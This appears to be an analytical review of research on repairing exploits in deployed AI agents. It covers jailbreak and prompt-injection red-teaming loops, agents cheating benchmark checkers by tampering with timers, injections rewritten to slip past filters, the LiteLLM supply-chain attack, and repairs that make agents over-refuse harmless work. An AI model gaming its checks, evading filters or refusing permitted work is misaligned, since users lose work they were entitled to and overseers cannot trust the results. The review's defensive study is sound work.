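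Most of this happens before any incident, because the victims are simulated. OpenAI writes that it can also feed techniques from real attacks into the same loop, which would make it fleet-wide learning in the full sense, but it gives no example. It also did not publish attack success rates from before or after the retraining, or say when it discovered the attacks. The announcement therefore shows that the loop can deliver a fix to everyone, but not how long that takes or how much safer the agent becomes.

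The loop works well for hijacking because the simulator can check whether the agent sent the letter, but a bad bargain is harder to score. A developer could simulate negotiations in which it knows the seller's true costs, as Zhu and colleagues did, and reward the attacker for every dollar the buyer overpays. The developer would then have to train the buyer to resist without teaching it to reject fair offers.

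### Does the attacker keep finding new exploits?

Reinforcement learning could also make the attacker repetitive. If one trick works, training makes the attacker use it more, and the developer may end up with thousands of examples of a single exploit.

Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, used two small open-weight models, one as the attacker and one as the defender. In each round, the attacker wrote 16 prompts for each of 96 harmful requests, trying to make the defender comply. A third model judged whether each prompt had succeeded, and the attacker was rewarded only for success. Tava then measured how much the prompts for the same request differed in meaning, on a scale where the untrained attacker scored 1.

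| Set-up | Variety after 12 rounds | Variety after 24 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Defender never retrained | 0.496 | 0.519 |
| Defender retrained every two rounds | 0.891 | 0.552 |
| Defender retrained every two rounds, attacker's learning rate halved | 0.995 | 0.705 |

Retraining the defender delayed the loss of variety in the attacker's prompts but didn't prevent it. In the last four rounds with a retrained defender and a normal learning rate, 83% to 88% of the prompts opened with the same four words.

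From the first round, the successful prompts were less varied than the rest, and a prompt that resembled an earlier success was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed. Tava therefore suspects that rewarding only success makes the attacker's prompts less varied. A developer could also reward originality, as other researchers have tried, but Tava did not test this. OpenAI reports that its Atlas attacker found strategies that were missing from its human testing and from outside reports. It mentions no reward for variety, so the attacker's prompts may still become less varied as training continues.

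The timing in Tava's results is uncertain because each set-up ran only once. The first two set-ups were identical for the first two rounds, yet their variety scores already differed by 0.16. The defender was also retrained only lightly, for about 12 steps each time, and 57% to 65% of attacks still succeeded near the end. An attacker has little reason to try something new while its favourite trick works. If each repair had blocked that trick, the attacker might have had to find another.

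### Pooling repairs

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that closes exploits one by one in the programs that check whether an AI agent has solved a benchmark task. An agent can cheat such a checker, for instance by tampering with the computer's timer so that slow code appears to run infinitely fast. The experiment tests whether a repair found in one place helps elsewhere, but it isn't a direct test of deployed agents because the system being exploited is the checker.

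The loop uses three roles. A hacker tries to pass the check without doing the task, a fixer changes the checker to block whatever worked, and a solver tries the task honestly to make sure the checker still accepts real solutions. The hacker then has to find another way to cheat the check. The researchers added a shared pool so that fixers working on different tasks could exchange repairs, and they let the hacker read the checker's source code.

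KernelBench's 100 tasks, which involve writing fast code for graphics chips, all use the same checker. To test the repairs, the researchers had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, carry out exploits that other people had published. These succeeded 62% of the time against the original checker and 52% after a loop with neither addition. The rate fell to 6% with the pool alone, 2% with source code alone, and 0% with both. The final checker for the task they examined contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own.

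Pooling helped much less on Terminal Bench, where the tasks have less in common. Letting the hacker read the source code cut the success of known exploits from 56.2% to 45.9%, and adding the pool lowered it only to 39.5%. Copies of a single agent product resemble the KernelBench tasks because they share a model and a harness. Products different companies have built on the same model are probably closer to the Terminal Bench tasks, and a harness repair for one may do little for another.

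The results also support OpenAI's argument that a developer's inside knowledge gives its own attacker an advantage. On one KernelBench task, hackers with access to the source code twice found a way to slow down the reference program so that their own looked fast. The stronger model, which could not see the code, didn't find it in 49 attempts.

The full KernelBench run took about 24 hours, but it produced bad repairs. To save computing time, the researchers had replaced the solver with one fixed reference solution for each task. None of these solutions used PyTorch's standard method for submitting custom GPU code, so the fixers had no sign that they were blocking that method along with the exploits. The final checker rejected every honest solution in the test. After the researchers had a model loosen two of the defences, the checker accepted 98% of Gemini's solutions and 92% of Claude Opus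 4.7's, and still stopped all the attacks.

One fixer noticed the fault during the run and corrected it, but the next update from the pool brought the faulty version back. On Terminal Bench, the share of honest solutions that passed fell from 76.1% to 65.2%, even though a model did act as the solver. Similarly, a repair against one dishonest seller could make every copy of a shopping agent refuse honest sellers.

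### When an update does the damage

The attackers behind the malicious LiteLLM package used the channel that normally delivers repairs, so they did not need to trick any agent. According to the LiteLLM company's account in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), its build system ran a security scanner called Trivy without specifying which version to use, and a compromised version apparently gave the attackers LiteLLM's publishing passwords. They then released two versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and access keys from the computers that ran them. One did so during installation, before the user had started any program.

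The malicious versions of LiteLLM were online for 2 hours 32 minutes, and people and automated systems downloaded them more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* had earlier counted nearly 47,000 downloads, assuming that PyPI removed the package after 46 minutes. But FutureSearch's timeline shows its staff downloading the malware 33 minutes after that, so PyPI's later figures are more credible. FutureSearch also found that 88% of the 2,337 packages that depend directly on LiteLLM had version requirements that would have allowed a malicious version.

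The quarantine stopped new downloads, but the stolen passwords kept working until their owners changed them. LiteLLM paused all releases while it investigated. It published a clean new version on 30 March, six days after the attack, according to its *Security Update* (2026).

PyPI now suggests that programmers wait before installing new releases, for example for three days. Even a one-day wait would have kept out both malicious LiteLLM versions. But if programmers also waited three days to install security fixes, they would stay exposed for three more days. Dependabot and Renovate, two widely used tools for updating packages, avoid this by skipping the wait for security updates.

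A developer that hosts its own model can take a similar precaution by giving an update to a small share of users first. This catches only problems that the developer measures or users dislike. OpenAI tested the flattering version of GPT-4o on a small group before releasing it to everyone, and the results looked good because those users seemed to like it.

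## Does a repair still hold once exploiters adapt to it?

Before releasing a repair, a developer can check that it stops the original exploit. Exploiters can then look for a way around the repair, and may only need to change the exploit slightly. Much of the research on this concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse. A jailbreak comes from the user rather than from a counterparty trying to trick the user's agent, but the developer's problem is similar, because it has to stop new attacks after seeing only a few.

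### One example per strategy

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers repair a model quickly after seeing a few successful jailbreaks, instead of trying to build one that resists them all. They tested the idea with six jailbreak strategies on GPT-4o and two small open-weight models. Starting from one successful example of each strategy, a language model made 1,000 attempts per strategy to write similar prompts. The researchers used the results to retrain a classifier that screens each prompt before the main model reads it.

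After this repair, new attacks using the same strategies succeeded 99.6% less often, and attacks using altered versions of them succeeded 93.6% less often. About 12% of all test attacks still succeeded when the classifier was trained only on the observed examples, compared with about 1.3% when the training set also included the generated prompts. Rules that matched patterns in the text also did well against the original strategies, but they lost much more of their effect against the altered ones than the classifier did.

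This is encouraging for a developer that has confirmed only one incident. But the researchers chose one altered version of each strategy in advance, so the attacks did not adapt to the repair. A real exploiter sees which attempts fail and changes the next one, and can also simply try again. If every attempt had an independent 1.3% chance of success, an exploiter who made 100 attempts would have a 73% chance of succeeding at least once, and could then reuse whatever had worked. Real attempts are not independent, and the remaining successes may come mostly from one strategy, but in that case an exploiter would soon learn to use it.

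Peng and colleagues also assume the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. They think rapid response suits failures that each do little harm, because the developer has time to make repairs before the damage adds up. A $3 loss does little harm, but the developer may well never recognise it. They also warn that attackers who know how the defence works may be able to design new attacks that get around it.

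### Opponents that respond to the repair

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) tested a repair loop against attackers that adapt. After each episode, a judge, which is a separate call to the same model that runs the agent, reads the full record and decides whether the agent did something harmful. If it did, the system turns the failure into a short written policy on what to look for and how to respond, and files related policies under more general ones. Before each later episode, the system adds up to three relevant policies, along with the general ones above them, to the agent's instructions. The model's weights never change. This is very close to fleet-wide learning through instructions, because a failure in one episode helps protect later ones.

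Two automated attackers, AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, sent jailbreaks to the agent and rewrote their prompts based on its responses, with a fixed number of queries for each harmful request. The researchers ran the same attackers against four existing defences that do not learn from the agent's failures.

| Agent's model | Attacker | Success with no defence | Success against the best fixed defence | Success against Self-Evolving Defense |
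|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

The loop made a large difference for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which started with the least resistance. In three of the four tests on the other models, the best fixed defence came within 3.5 percentage points of the loop. A developer whose model already resists most jailbreaks would probably gain much less from this kind of loop.

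Le and colleagues also measured how much the benefit depends on continued learning. They let X-Teaming attack an agent running on GLM-5.2 and stopped adding policies after the first 100 harmful requests. Over the whole run, the attacker succeeded 13.4% of the time, compared with 23.4% against an undefended agent and 9.4% when the system kept learning. So the early policies still helped against an attacker that kept adapting, and later policies helped further.

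A repair can also make exploitation harder without stopping it. Out of 100 harmful requests, AutoDAN-Turbo got an undefended DeepSeek agent to comply with 98, in a median of 3 rounds of rewriting. Against Self-Evolving Defense, it succeeded on 10, in a median of 11.5 rounds.

These attackers could see only the agent's responses, and the adaptive tests covered only jailbreaks. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents, Le and colleagues also cut the success rate of prompt injections from 49.0% to 0.42%, but those injections did not adapt to the defence. The system may be less effective, they acknowledge, against attacks that differ substantially from earlier failures, and a determined exploiter would try to find such attacks.

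*CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested prompt injection directly and gave the attacker more information. It describes a filter that checks outside text before an agent reads it, and a slower component that writes new detection rules when an injection gets through. The researchers collected 200 injections of kinds that the filter had no rules for. One round of rule-writing cut the injections' success rate on three agents from 77–80% to about 39%. Almost all the improvement came from three of the nine attack families, whose success rates fell to nearly zero. Four others still succeeded at least 83% of the time, and the remaining two had never worked.

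The repair consisted of four new rules. Liang and colleagues gave these rules to a language model and had it rewrite 113 injections that the filter now blocked on one of the agents. The model had five tries at each injection, and the only feedback after each try was whether the filter had blocked the text. Fifty of the injections could not get through because the rules matched the attacker's actual target, which the rewritten text had to keep. The model got 38 of the other 63 past the filter. The researchers fed these 38 back into the system, and a single update caught all of them, while false alarms on harmless text rose from 0.4% to 2.0%.

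So the defender can catch up after an attacker has read its rules. But Liang and colleagues checked the update on the same 38 texts that had prompted it, and they do not report giving the attacker another turn. An attacker that got past the original rules in 60% of the cases where it had a chance could quite possibly get past the updated ones too. The figures also describe only the filter, so some of the 38 texts might not have influenced the agent anyway.

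Writing the original four rules was also harder than the quick update suggests. Of the system's 77 runs, 59 ended without an acceptable rule. The other 18 produced 24 rules, but 20 were too broad to keep. A developer that automates its repairs should therefore expect many incidents to produce no repair at first.

### Attackers who can read the patch

Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, report a much bleaker result for software. They had two AI agents take turns on five programs with security flaws. The defender changed the code to remove a flaw, and the attacker tried to break the changed program. The attacker could read the defender's patches, and the defender could see the attacker's exploits. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code first.

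The attackers' 115 wins may not all have involved getting around a working repair, because the attacker also won if the defender's change would not build or broke one of the program's normal functions. Heldt and colleagues reviewed only five rounds in detail, and they caution against treating every win as a bypass. The 117 rounds were also not independent trials, because the same agents continued from one round to the next with the software as they had left it.

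AI agents also struggled to repair the flaws even when nobody attacked the finished repair. In a separate test of this kind on the same five programs, repairs to two of the programs scored an average of zero, and repairs to a third scored 0.083 out of 1. These three programs account for 47 of the 117 rounds, so many of the attacker's wins may reflect poor repairs rather than successful adaptation. In one of the reviewed rounds, the patch did stop the original exploit, and the attacker read the patch and later broke in anyway. This shows that adaptation happens, but a single case can't show how often.

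The researchers also looked at 524 periods of the defender's work in which the original exploit had stopped working and they had tested at least one other. Another exploit succeeded in 92 of them (about 18%). That is not a reliable general rate, because some of the periods cover half-finished repairs and many come from the same sessions. But a developer that reran only the original exploit would have missed all 92 cases.

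How far these results apply to AI agents depends on the kind of repair. A new permission rule in a harness is ordinary code, so if the harness runs on users' computers, exploiters can read the change as the attacker did in this study. Retraining a hosted model reveals less, because exploiters see only the model's responses. Its effects are also harder to predict than those of a code patch, since it may protect against exploits that resemble the ones in the training data, or change unrelated behaviour. The same injection can also fail nine times against a model and work on the tenth. The 18% is therefore a reason to be cautious about repairs to a harness, but the 115 wins are a poor guide to how a retrained model will perform.

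Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reports that Elad Meged, a founding engineer at the security company Novee Security, found a series of weaknesses in Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent in automated workflows on a software project. Anthropic patched each one, but Meged said that each patch moved the line between what counted as safe and unsafe, which "told us exactly where to look next". By his account, the attacks became harder to detect each time, and in the final round his team was recovering secrets by a route that none of the earlier fixes had blocked.

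Each fix closed the hole Meged had reported, and he does not think the fixes were careless. He attributes the problem to how the parts of a harness depend on one another. One part approves a step as safe, and a later part relies on that approval in a situation where it no longer holds. He recommends that harnesses check again when they use the result. On his view, Anthropic stopped individual exploits but left the weakness they shared. He reported similar gaps in coding agents from Google and OpenAI.

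The article quotes no response from Anthropic, so this is one side's account. Anthropic did pay bounties across the rounds, which suggests it accepted the findings as genuine. Meged thinks the company was right to pay, but worries that a separate payment for each bypass encourages a vendor to treat each problem as closed. He prefers Google's description of its own fix as an "Update to the Trust Model", because Google was acknowledging a structural problem.

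A developer can reveal less about a repair by making it on its own servers, where outsiders cannot read the code. Exploiters can still send the same text before and after the change and compare the results, but they have to guess at the rule. Secrecy also hinders researchers like Meged, who use the same information to find and report the flaws that remain. The CAITLYN experiment doesn't show how much secrecy would help, because it had no comparison attacker without access to the rules.

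### KataGo's rings

Experiments on the board game Go have followed repair and adaptation for much longer. KataGo is an open-source program that plays Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat KataGo by having them play against a frozen copy of it. The first attacker won 99.9% of its games by tricking KataGo into passing too early, but only when KataGo played without looking ahead.

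The researchers blocked this trick with a fixed rule and trained a new attacker, which found a different weakness. KataGo misjudges the danger to its own stones when they form a ring, and can let the attacker capture the whole group. The new attacker won over 97% of its games even when KataGo looked far enough ahead to play at a superhuman level, though the attacker played Go badly enough that amateurs could beat it. Human experts also learned to exploit this weakness and beat KataGo consistently without a computer's help.

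In December 2022, KataGo's developer began to include ring positions in its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that the retrained program never lost to the original ring attacker. They then trained that attacker further against the new version, using only 8% of the computing power that had gone into the defence, and it won 92% of its games. They also found a new weakness, unrelated to rings, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. The developer added examples of the newer attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024, but Tseng and colleagues trained another ring attacker that beat the updated program in most games.

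They also ran their own, longer repair loop of nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker until KataGo's results stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. They then tested the final KataGo against an attacker that had played no part in the loop.

| Version of KataGo | Attacker | Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
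|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before repair | Original ring attacker | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Ring attacker, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| End of 2023 | Ring attacker, trained further again | 4,096 | 65% |
| End of 2023 | New attacker using the two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Another ring attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of repair | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
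| After nine rounds of repair | Attacker from outside the nine rounds | 512 | 81% |

The repairs made KataGo harder to beat. Attackers generally do worse when KataGo examines more positions, so the fairest comparison is between rows with the same number of positions. At 4,096 positions, the attackers' win rate fell from 97% before the repairs to 65% about a year after the repairs began. That is still a very poor result for a superhuman player, since amateurs can beat these attackers.

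After the nine rounds, the outside attacker also used a ring. The rings differed in size and in the stones inside them, but people find these differences trivial and can easily teach a beginner to defend against all of them. KataGo learned to handle the rings it had trained on without learning what they had in common. The rings look like one exploit family to a person, but they worked as many separate ones against these repairs. The ten-round limit in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* depends on a repair that covers the whole family. To check that, a developer has to train or hire new attackers and see whether they get through, because describing the family doesn't show that the repair covers it.

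Switching to a different type of neural network didn't help either. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program on a vision transformer, which KataGo doesn't use, and ring attacks beat that too. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) also tested transformer-based networks against the ring attacker of Wang and colleagues. Resisting that attacker would be only a first step, since the retrained KataGo also beat it and then lost to its successors.

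The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, says that defending against any fixed attack "was quick and easy", and suggests that a working defence might build on this. A developer that repairs its model often enough might keep making exploiters start again. The Go experiments don't show whether this would work, because each attacker trained against a version of KataGo that stayed the same throughout the attacker's training.

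The attackers could also run KataGo's network on any position as often as they liked, which exploiters of a hosted agent usually can't do. The attacker from outside the nine rounds used about 500 days of computing on a single graphics processor before it won 60% of its games at 256 positions per move. An exploiter that sent messages to a shopping agent on a comparable scale might attract attention.

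In other respects, Go is unusually favorable to the defender. A player has a limited set of moves, the winner is always clear at the end, and playing well doesn't conflict with resisting tricks. Tseng and colleagues chose the game partly for these advantages, none of which a shopping agent has.

### Refusing harmless requests

Many repairs make an agent more suspicious, so it may start refusing things it should accept. CAITLYN's false alarms rose from 0.4% to 2.0%, and an increase of that size can outweigh a repair's benefit if the exploit is rare. Suppose exploiters succeed in 10 of every million episodes, taking $3 each time, and the agent reads one outside text per episode. A repair that stops all of these incidents saves users $30 per million episodes. If it also raises false alarms by 1.6 percentage points, it blocks about 16,000 more harmless texts. The repair then does more harm than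 good if each wrongful block costs a user more than about a fifth of a cent.

If the exploit would otherwise have spread to 10,000 episodes in a million, the same repair would save $30,000 and be worthwhile as long as each wrongful block cost less than about $1.90. So a developer may reasonably hold back a crude filter while an exploit is rare and deploy it if incidents start to multiply, provided it would notice the increase.

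False-alarm rates also vary widely between benchmarks. CAITLYN blocked none of the harmless tasks in AgentDojo, but it blocked between 12.9% and 19.4% of the harmless conversations in another benchmark, where they resembled attacks. The defences that Liang and colleagues compared it with blocked at most 9.7% of these conversations.

Le and colleagues measured over-refusal by giving policies learned from harmful requests to an agent doing harmless tasks. A set of 14 policies, which the system had written after 11 failures, raised refusals from 0% to 5.1%. The agent's score fell from 66.9% to 64.7%, and to 63.1% when the system kept learning during the tasks. The judge marked some legitimate tasks as failures because they included a step that looks harmful on its own, and the system then wrote policies that blocked similar tasks. In a deployed fleet, one mistaken incident report could similarly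 restrict every user's agent.

Some of the existing defences did far worse. On simulated work with customer records, one of them cut a DeepSeek agent's completion rate on harmless tasks from 87% to 39%. It also lowered the success rate of hidden injections from 87% to 59%, but a company would be unlikely to keep an agent that failed at most of its ordinary work.

A developer can limit over-refusal by adjusting how suspicious a text must look before the classifier blocks it. Peng and colleagues set this threshold to keep the original refusal rate, and their repaired classifier refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before. They suspect the increase was small partly because the classifier had trained on harmless prompts from the same collection they used to test it. A developer should therefore test on harmless requests from a different source, ideally ones that resemble the exploit.

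A repair meant to stop an agent from accepting bad bargains could make it over-refuse, by rejecting fair offers or haggling for too long, and users would find this as hard to notice as a bad deal.

### Losing earlier protection

Retraining a model on a new exploit can also weaken what it learned about an old one. This mostly did not happen in the nine rounds that Tseng and colleagues ran. With a modest amount of search, each version of KataGo could usually beat the attacker it had just trained against and all the earlier ones, and the final version lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to attacks it had seen. The researchers attribute this to the pool of recent games used for training, which was large enough to include games from every earlier round. A developer that discards old incidents, perhaps for privacy reasons, could lose this protection.

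Adding separate detection rules is safer in this respect, because a new rule leaves the old ones in place. Liang and colleagues gave their system nine attack families one after another. It added four rules, and the share of held-out attacks it detected rose from 16% to 30%. It detected no fewer attacks from the earlier families, and its false-alarm rate stayed at 1.6%. In their separate test on complete agents, one attack family's success rate against one agent rose from 88% to 100% after the repair, but that family had only eight attacks, so this was one extra success.

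Written policies could also fail as their number grows. Self-Evolving Defense selects only a few policies for each task, so it may select newer ones in place of an older one that the agent needs. Shared repairs can also overwrite each other, as happened in Zhong and colleagues' experiment on benchmark checkers.

Protection is probably most at risk when a developer moves to a new model. Filters and permission rules can stay in place, but the new model has to be trained on whatever the old one learned from past exploits. If the developer has kept those exploits, it can run them all against the new model before release to see which ones work again.

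## How fast must repair be to make exploitation unprofitable?

Exploiters eventually got around many of the repairs in those experiments, but they often had to work harder to do it. If the extra work costs more than the exploit earns, even an imperfect repair can protect users. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Subhabrata Majumdar and Rajlakshmi Chavan work out how quickly a developer has to find and repair exploits to make exploitation unprofitable, and when continued repairs will eventually stop every exploit.

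### Does the developer ever finish?

Majumdar and Chavan divide time into rounds. In each round, the developer looks for exploits through its own tests or incident reports and repairs what it finds. They prove that the developer will eventually repair every exploit in any finite set if it has at least some minimum chance of finding each open exploit in every round, each repair works by the next round, and later updates don't undo the repairs.

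If the developer has at least a chance ε of finding a given exploit in each round, the chance that it is still open after t rounds is at most (1 − ε)^t. With N exploits, the chance that any of them is still open is at most N(1 − ε)^t, which shrinks towards zero as t grows. With 1,000 exploits and a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding each one per round, the developer can be 99% sure of having repaired them all after about 11,500 rounds.

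The guarantee fails for exploits that the developer has no chance of finding, which can stay open forever. An example is a small overcharge that no monitor or user notices.

The chance of finding an exploit can also shrink over time, perhaps because testers lose interest in an old trick. Majumdar and Chavan show that the developer will still eventually find it if the sum of the chances over all rounds grows without limit. This happens, for example, if the chance is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on. If the chance instead falls from 1/4 to 1/9 to 1/16 and so on, the developer has a 50% chance of never finding the exploit.

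The set of exploits may also grow, because an agent that gains a new tool or reads longer documents can be exploited in more ways. The developer may then repair each exploit eventually but always have some still open, and an exploiter needs only one. If a new exploit appears every day and each takes ten days to repair, about ten are open on a typical day.

### Repairing whole families

The developer finishes much sooner if each repair stops a whole family of exploits. Suppose there are 1,000 exploits and each round turns up one at random, possibly one already repaired. Repairing them all one by one takes about 7,485 rounds on average (N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N), where N is the number of exploits). The first 500 take only about 693 rounds, but the last one takes 1,000 on average, because nearly every round turns up an exploit the developer has already repaired.

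Now suppose the 1,000 exploits fall into 20 families of 50, and each repair covers a whole family. The same formula with N = 20 gives about 72 rounds, roughly a hundredth as many as before. General repairs can be worth trying even if they are unreliable. If only one in four fixes its family and the other three do no damage, the developer needs about 288 rounds.

General repairs also help when repairs don't last. If every repair has a 1-in-10,000 chance of lapsing in any round, a developer that repairs exploits one by one will still have about 91 of the 1,000 open, however long it continues. If it repairs the 20 families instead, it will have all 1,000 exploits covered about 96% of the time.

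Families of equal size are the favourable case, though. If one of the 20 families contained only one exploit, the developer would wait 1,000 rounds on average for that exploit.

Real families of attacks seem to vary greatly in size and in how widely they work. In the public competition behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, the largest group of nearly identical attacks had 63 submissions and worked on 21 of the 41 harmful behaviours, across 9 models. Participants may have converged on templates they already knew, so the group's size doesn't show how common the weakness is. In the competition reported in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), most attacks were tailored to one behaviour and one model, but a significant minority worked more widely with minimal changes. A developer might therefore stop many attacks with a few broad repairs, then have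 to fix many narrower weaknesses one at a time.

Both studies grouped attacks by similarity, which doesn't establish that one repair would stop a whole group. The ring attacks on KataGo also looked alike to people, yet repairing one did not stop all the others.

### When does an exploiter give up?

Exploiters can make money until repairs are finished, so Majumdar and Chavan also model the exploiter's decision. They use a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other sees it before responding. Here the developer commits to two speeds, and the exploiter then decides how hard to look for an exploit.

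The developer's discovery rate, m, is the speed at which it finds a weakness before anyone has exploited it, mainly through testing. At a rate of 0.5 per day, finding a weakness takes two days on average. Its repair rate, μ, is the speed at which it fixes a weakness once someone has begun exploiting it, so the average exposure window is 1/μ days. Learning from incidents can raise only μ, because an incident occurs only when someone exploits a weakness before the developer finds it.

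The exploiter pays c dollars upfront for each unit of effort, and each unit adds r to its own daily discovery rate. With a units of effort, it finds the exploit before the developer does with probability ra / (ra + m). It then earns v dollars a day until the repair arrives. Its expected profit is therefore

(v/μ) × ra / (ra + m) − ca.

Consider a very small amount of effort. Per unit, it adds about r/m to the chance of winning a prize worth v/μ on average, so it brings in vr/(mμ) and costs c. If it brings in no more than it costs, the exploiter shouldn't start. Spending more won't help, because each further unit adds less to the chance of winning than the one before. The exploiter therefore gives up when

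m × μ ≥ vr/c.

Majumdar and Chavan call the right-hand side θ. It rises with the exploiter's earnings and search skill and falls with the cost of effort.

Suppose an exploit earns $1,000 a day, a unit of effort costs $5 and each unit adds 0.02 to the exploiter's daily discovery rate. Then θ = 1,000 × 0.02 / 5 = 4. If mμ is below 4, the exploiter's most profitable effort gives it a probability of 1 − √(mμ/θ) of finding the exploit before the developer does. Dividing this probability by μ gives the expected exposure in days, with zero days counted when the developer finds the exploit first.

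| Discovery rate m | Repair rate μ | Exploiter's best effort | Chance that it gets in first | Expected exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 75 units | 0.75 | 1.5 days |
| 0.5 | 2 | 25 units | 0.50 | 0.25 days |
| 0.5 | 8 | None | 0 | None |
| 2 | 0.5 | 100 units | 0.50 | 1 day |

In the first row, where repair takes two days on average, the exploiter spends $375 to make an average of $1,500. When the average repair takes half a day, the exploiter spends $125 to make $250. When repair takes three hours, the exploiter can't make a profit at any level of effort.

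These values are invented, but they show how demanding the condition can be. Microsoft took about five months to fix EchoLeak. If repair took that long and θ were 4, the developer would have to find each weakness within about two and a half minutes of its appearance to deter anyone.

Fast repair alone isn't enough either. If m were 0.1, the developer would have to finish repairs within 36 minutes on average, and as m approaches zero the required speed grows without limit. In this model, a developer that learns only from incidents never deters an exploiter, because the exploiter is certain to get in first with hardly any effort.

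Improving both speeds is often cheaper than improving one. Suppose that m and μ both start at 0.5, and that raising either by 1 costs the same. The developer can deter the exploiter by raising both to 2, a total increase of 3. Raising μ alone would mean taking it to 8, an increase of 7.5, which costs two and a half times as much. Whether deterrence is worth the cost to the developer depends on how much of the users' loss the developer would otherwise bear.

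### Exploiters who change their effort

Faster repair ends each compromise sooner and also gives the exploiter less reason to look for an exploit. A calculation that holds the exploiter's effort fixed leaves out the second effect.

If the exploiter in the first row of the table always spent 75 units, its chance of getting in first would stay at 0.75 however fast repair became. Expected exposure would fall from 1.5 days to 0.375 with μ = 2 and to 0.09 with μ = 8, but it would never reach zero. Because the exploiter adjusts its effort, exposure falls further, to 0.25 days with μ = 2 and to zero with μ = 8.

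With better discovery the adjustment goes the other way. When m rises from 0.5 to 2, the exploiter increases its effort from 75 to 100 units to stay in the race. A developer that ignored this could choose the wrong investment:

| Option, starting from m = 0.5 and μ = 0.5 | Expected exposure if effort stays at 75 units | Expected exposure after the exploiter adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the repair rate to 0.8 | 0.94 days | 0.85 days |
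| Raise the discovery rate to 2 | 0.86 days | 1.00 day |

Faster repair is a better choice than better discovery when the exploiter can respond, although better discovery seems preferable if the exploiter's effort is held fixed. The same problem arises when a developer tests its repair policy on a record of past attacks, because the attackers in the record can't respond. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) addresses this in ordinary software by simulating an attacker who chooses the action with the highest expected payoff at each step.

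More attacks after a repair therefore don't prove that the repair failed. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) reports the same pattern in an earlier model, where an attacker pays for each attempt and collects a fixed prize if any attempt succeeds. Suppose an attempt costs $5 and the prize is $1,000. If half of all attempts succeed, the attacker plans about 7. If the defender cuts the success rate to 1.35%, the attacker plans about 74 and still has a 63% chance of winning the prize. The attacker stops altogether only when the rate falls below about 0.5%. Peng and colleagues' repaired classifier let through about 1.3% of attacks, a rate that would provoke close to the maximum number of attempts at these prices.

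In numerical experiments on their own model, Majumdar and Chavan varied the cost of attacks and calculated the developer's best response. When attacks cost an eighth of the standard amount, the best policy was to spend only on repair. Compared with the best response of a developer that could invest only in discovery, this cut expected exposure from 0.79 to 0.30 time units and the developer's total cost, including its losses, from 6.57 to 4.10. So when exploiters are hard to keep out, it can be better to focus on removing them quickly.

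Majumdar and Chavan also simulated individual races between exploiter and developer, and the results agreed with the formulas to within 1%. The simulation drew its waiting times from the same distributions that the formulas assume, so this agreement checks only the algebra. Majumdar and Chavan describe their parameters as illustrative, and nobody has yet estimated θ for a real shopping agent.

### Losses across a whole fleet

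The number of deployed copies enters this model through v, since an exploit that works on more copies earns more per day. If v were ten times higher in the example, θ would be 40, and a developer with m = 0.5 would have to finish repairs within 18 minutes on average instead of three hours.

A larger fleet also produces more reports. A rough calculation, which comes neither from Majumdar and Chavan nor from any other published source, shows how the two effects compare. Suppose exploiters succeed in E episodes a day, each costing a user s dollars, and each of these episodes has a chance q of giving the developer a usable report. On average, the first usable report comes after 1/q exploited episodes, which have cost users s/q. The exploit then continues for the F days that the developer needs to build and distribute a repair. The expected loss is

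s/q + E × s × F.

The table uses a loss of $3 per episode, a 1-in-1,000 chance of a usable report and a fix that takes 14 days.

| Exploited episodes per day | Average time to first usable report | Loss before the report | Loss during the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 days | $3,000 | $420 |
| 100 | 10 days | $3,000 | $4,200 |
| 10,000 | 2.4 hours | $3,000 | $420,000 |
| 100,000 | 14 minutes | $3,000 | $4,200,000 |

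The loss before the report is the same in every row because it takes about 1,000 victims to produce a report, whatever the size of the fleet. A large fleet reaches that number sooner, but it also has more victims each day until the exploit is fixed. Above about 71 exploited episodes a day, most of the loss comes after the developer knows about the exploit.

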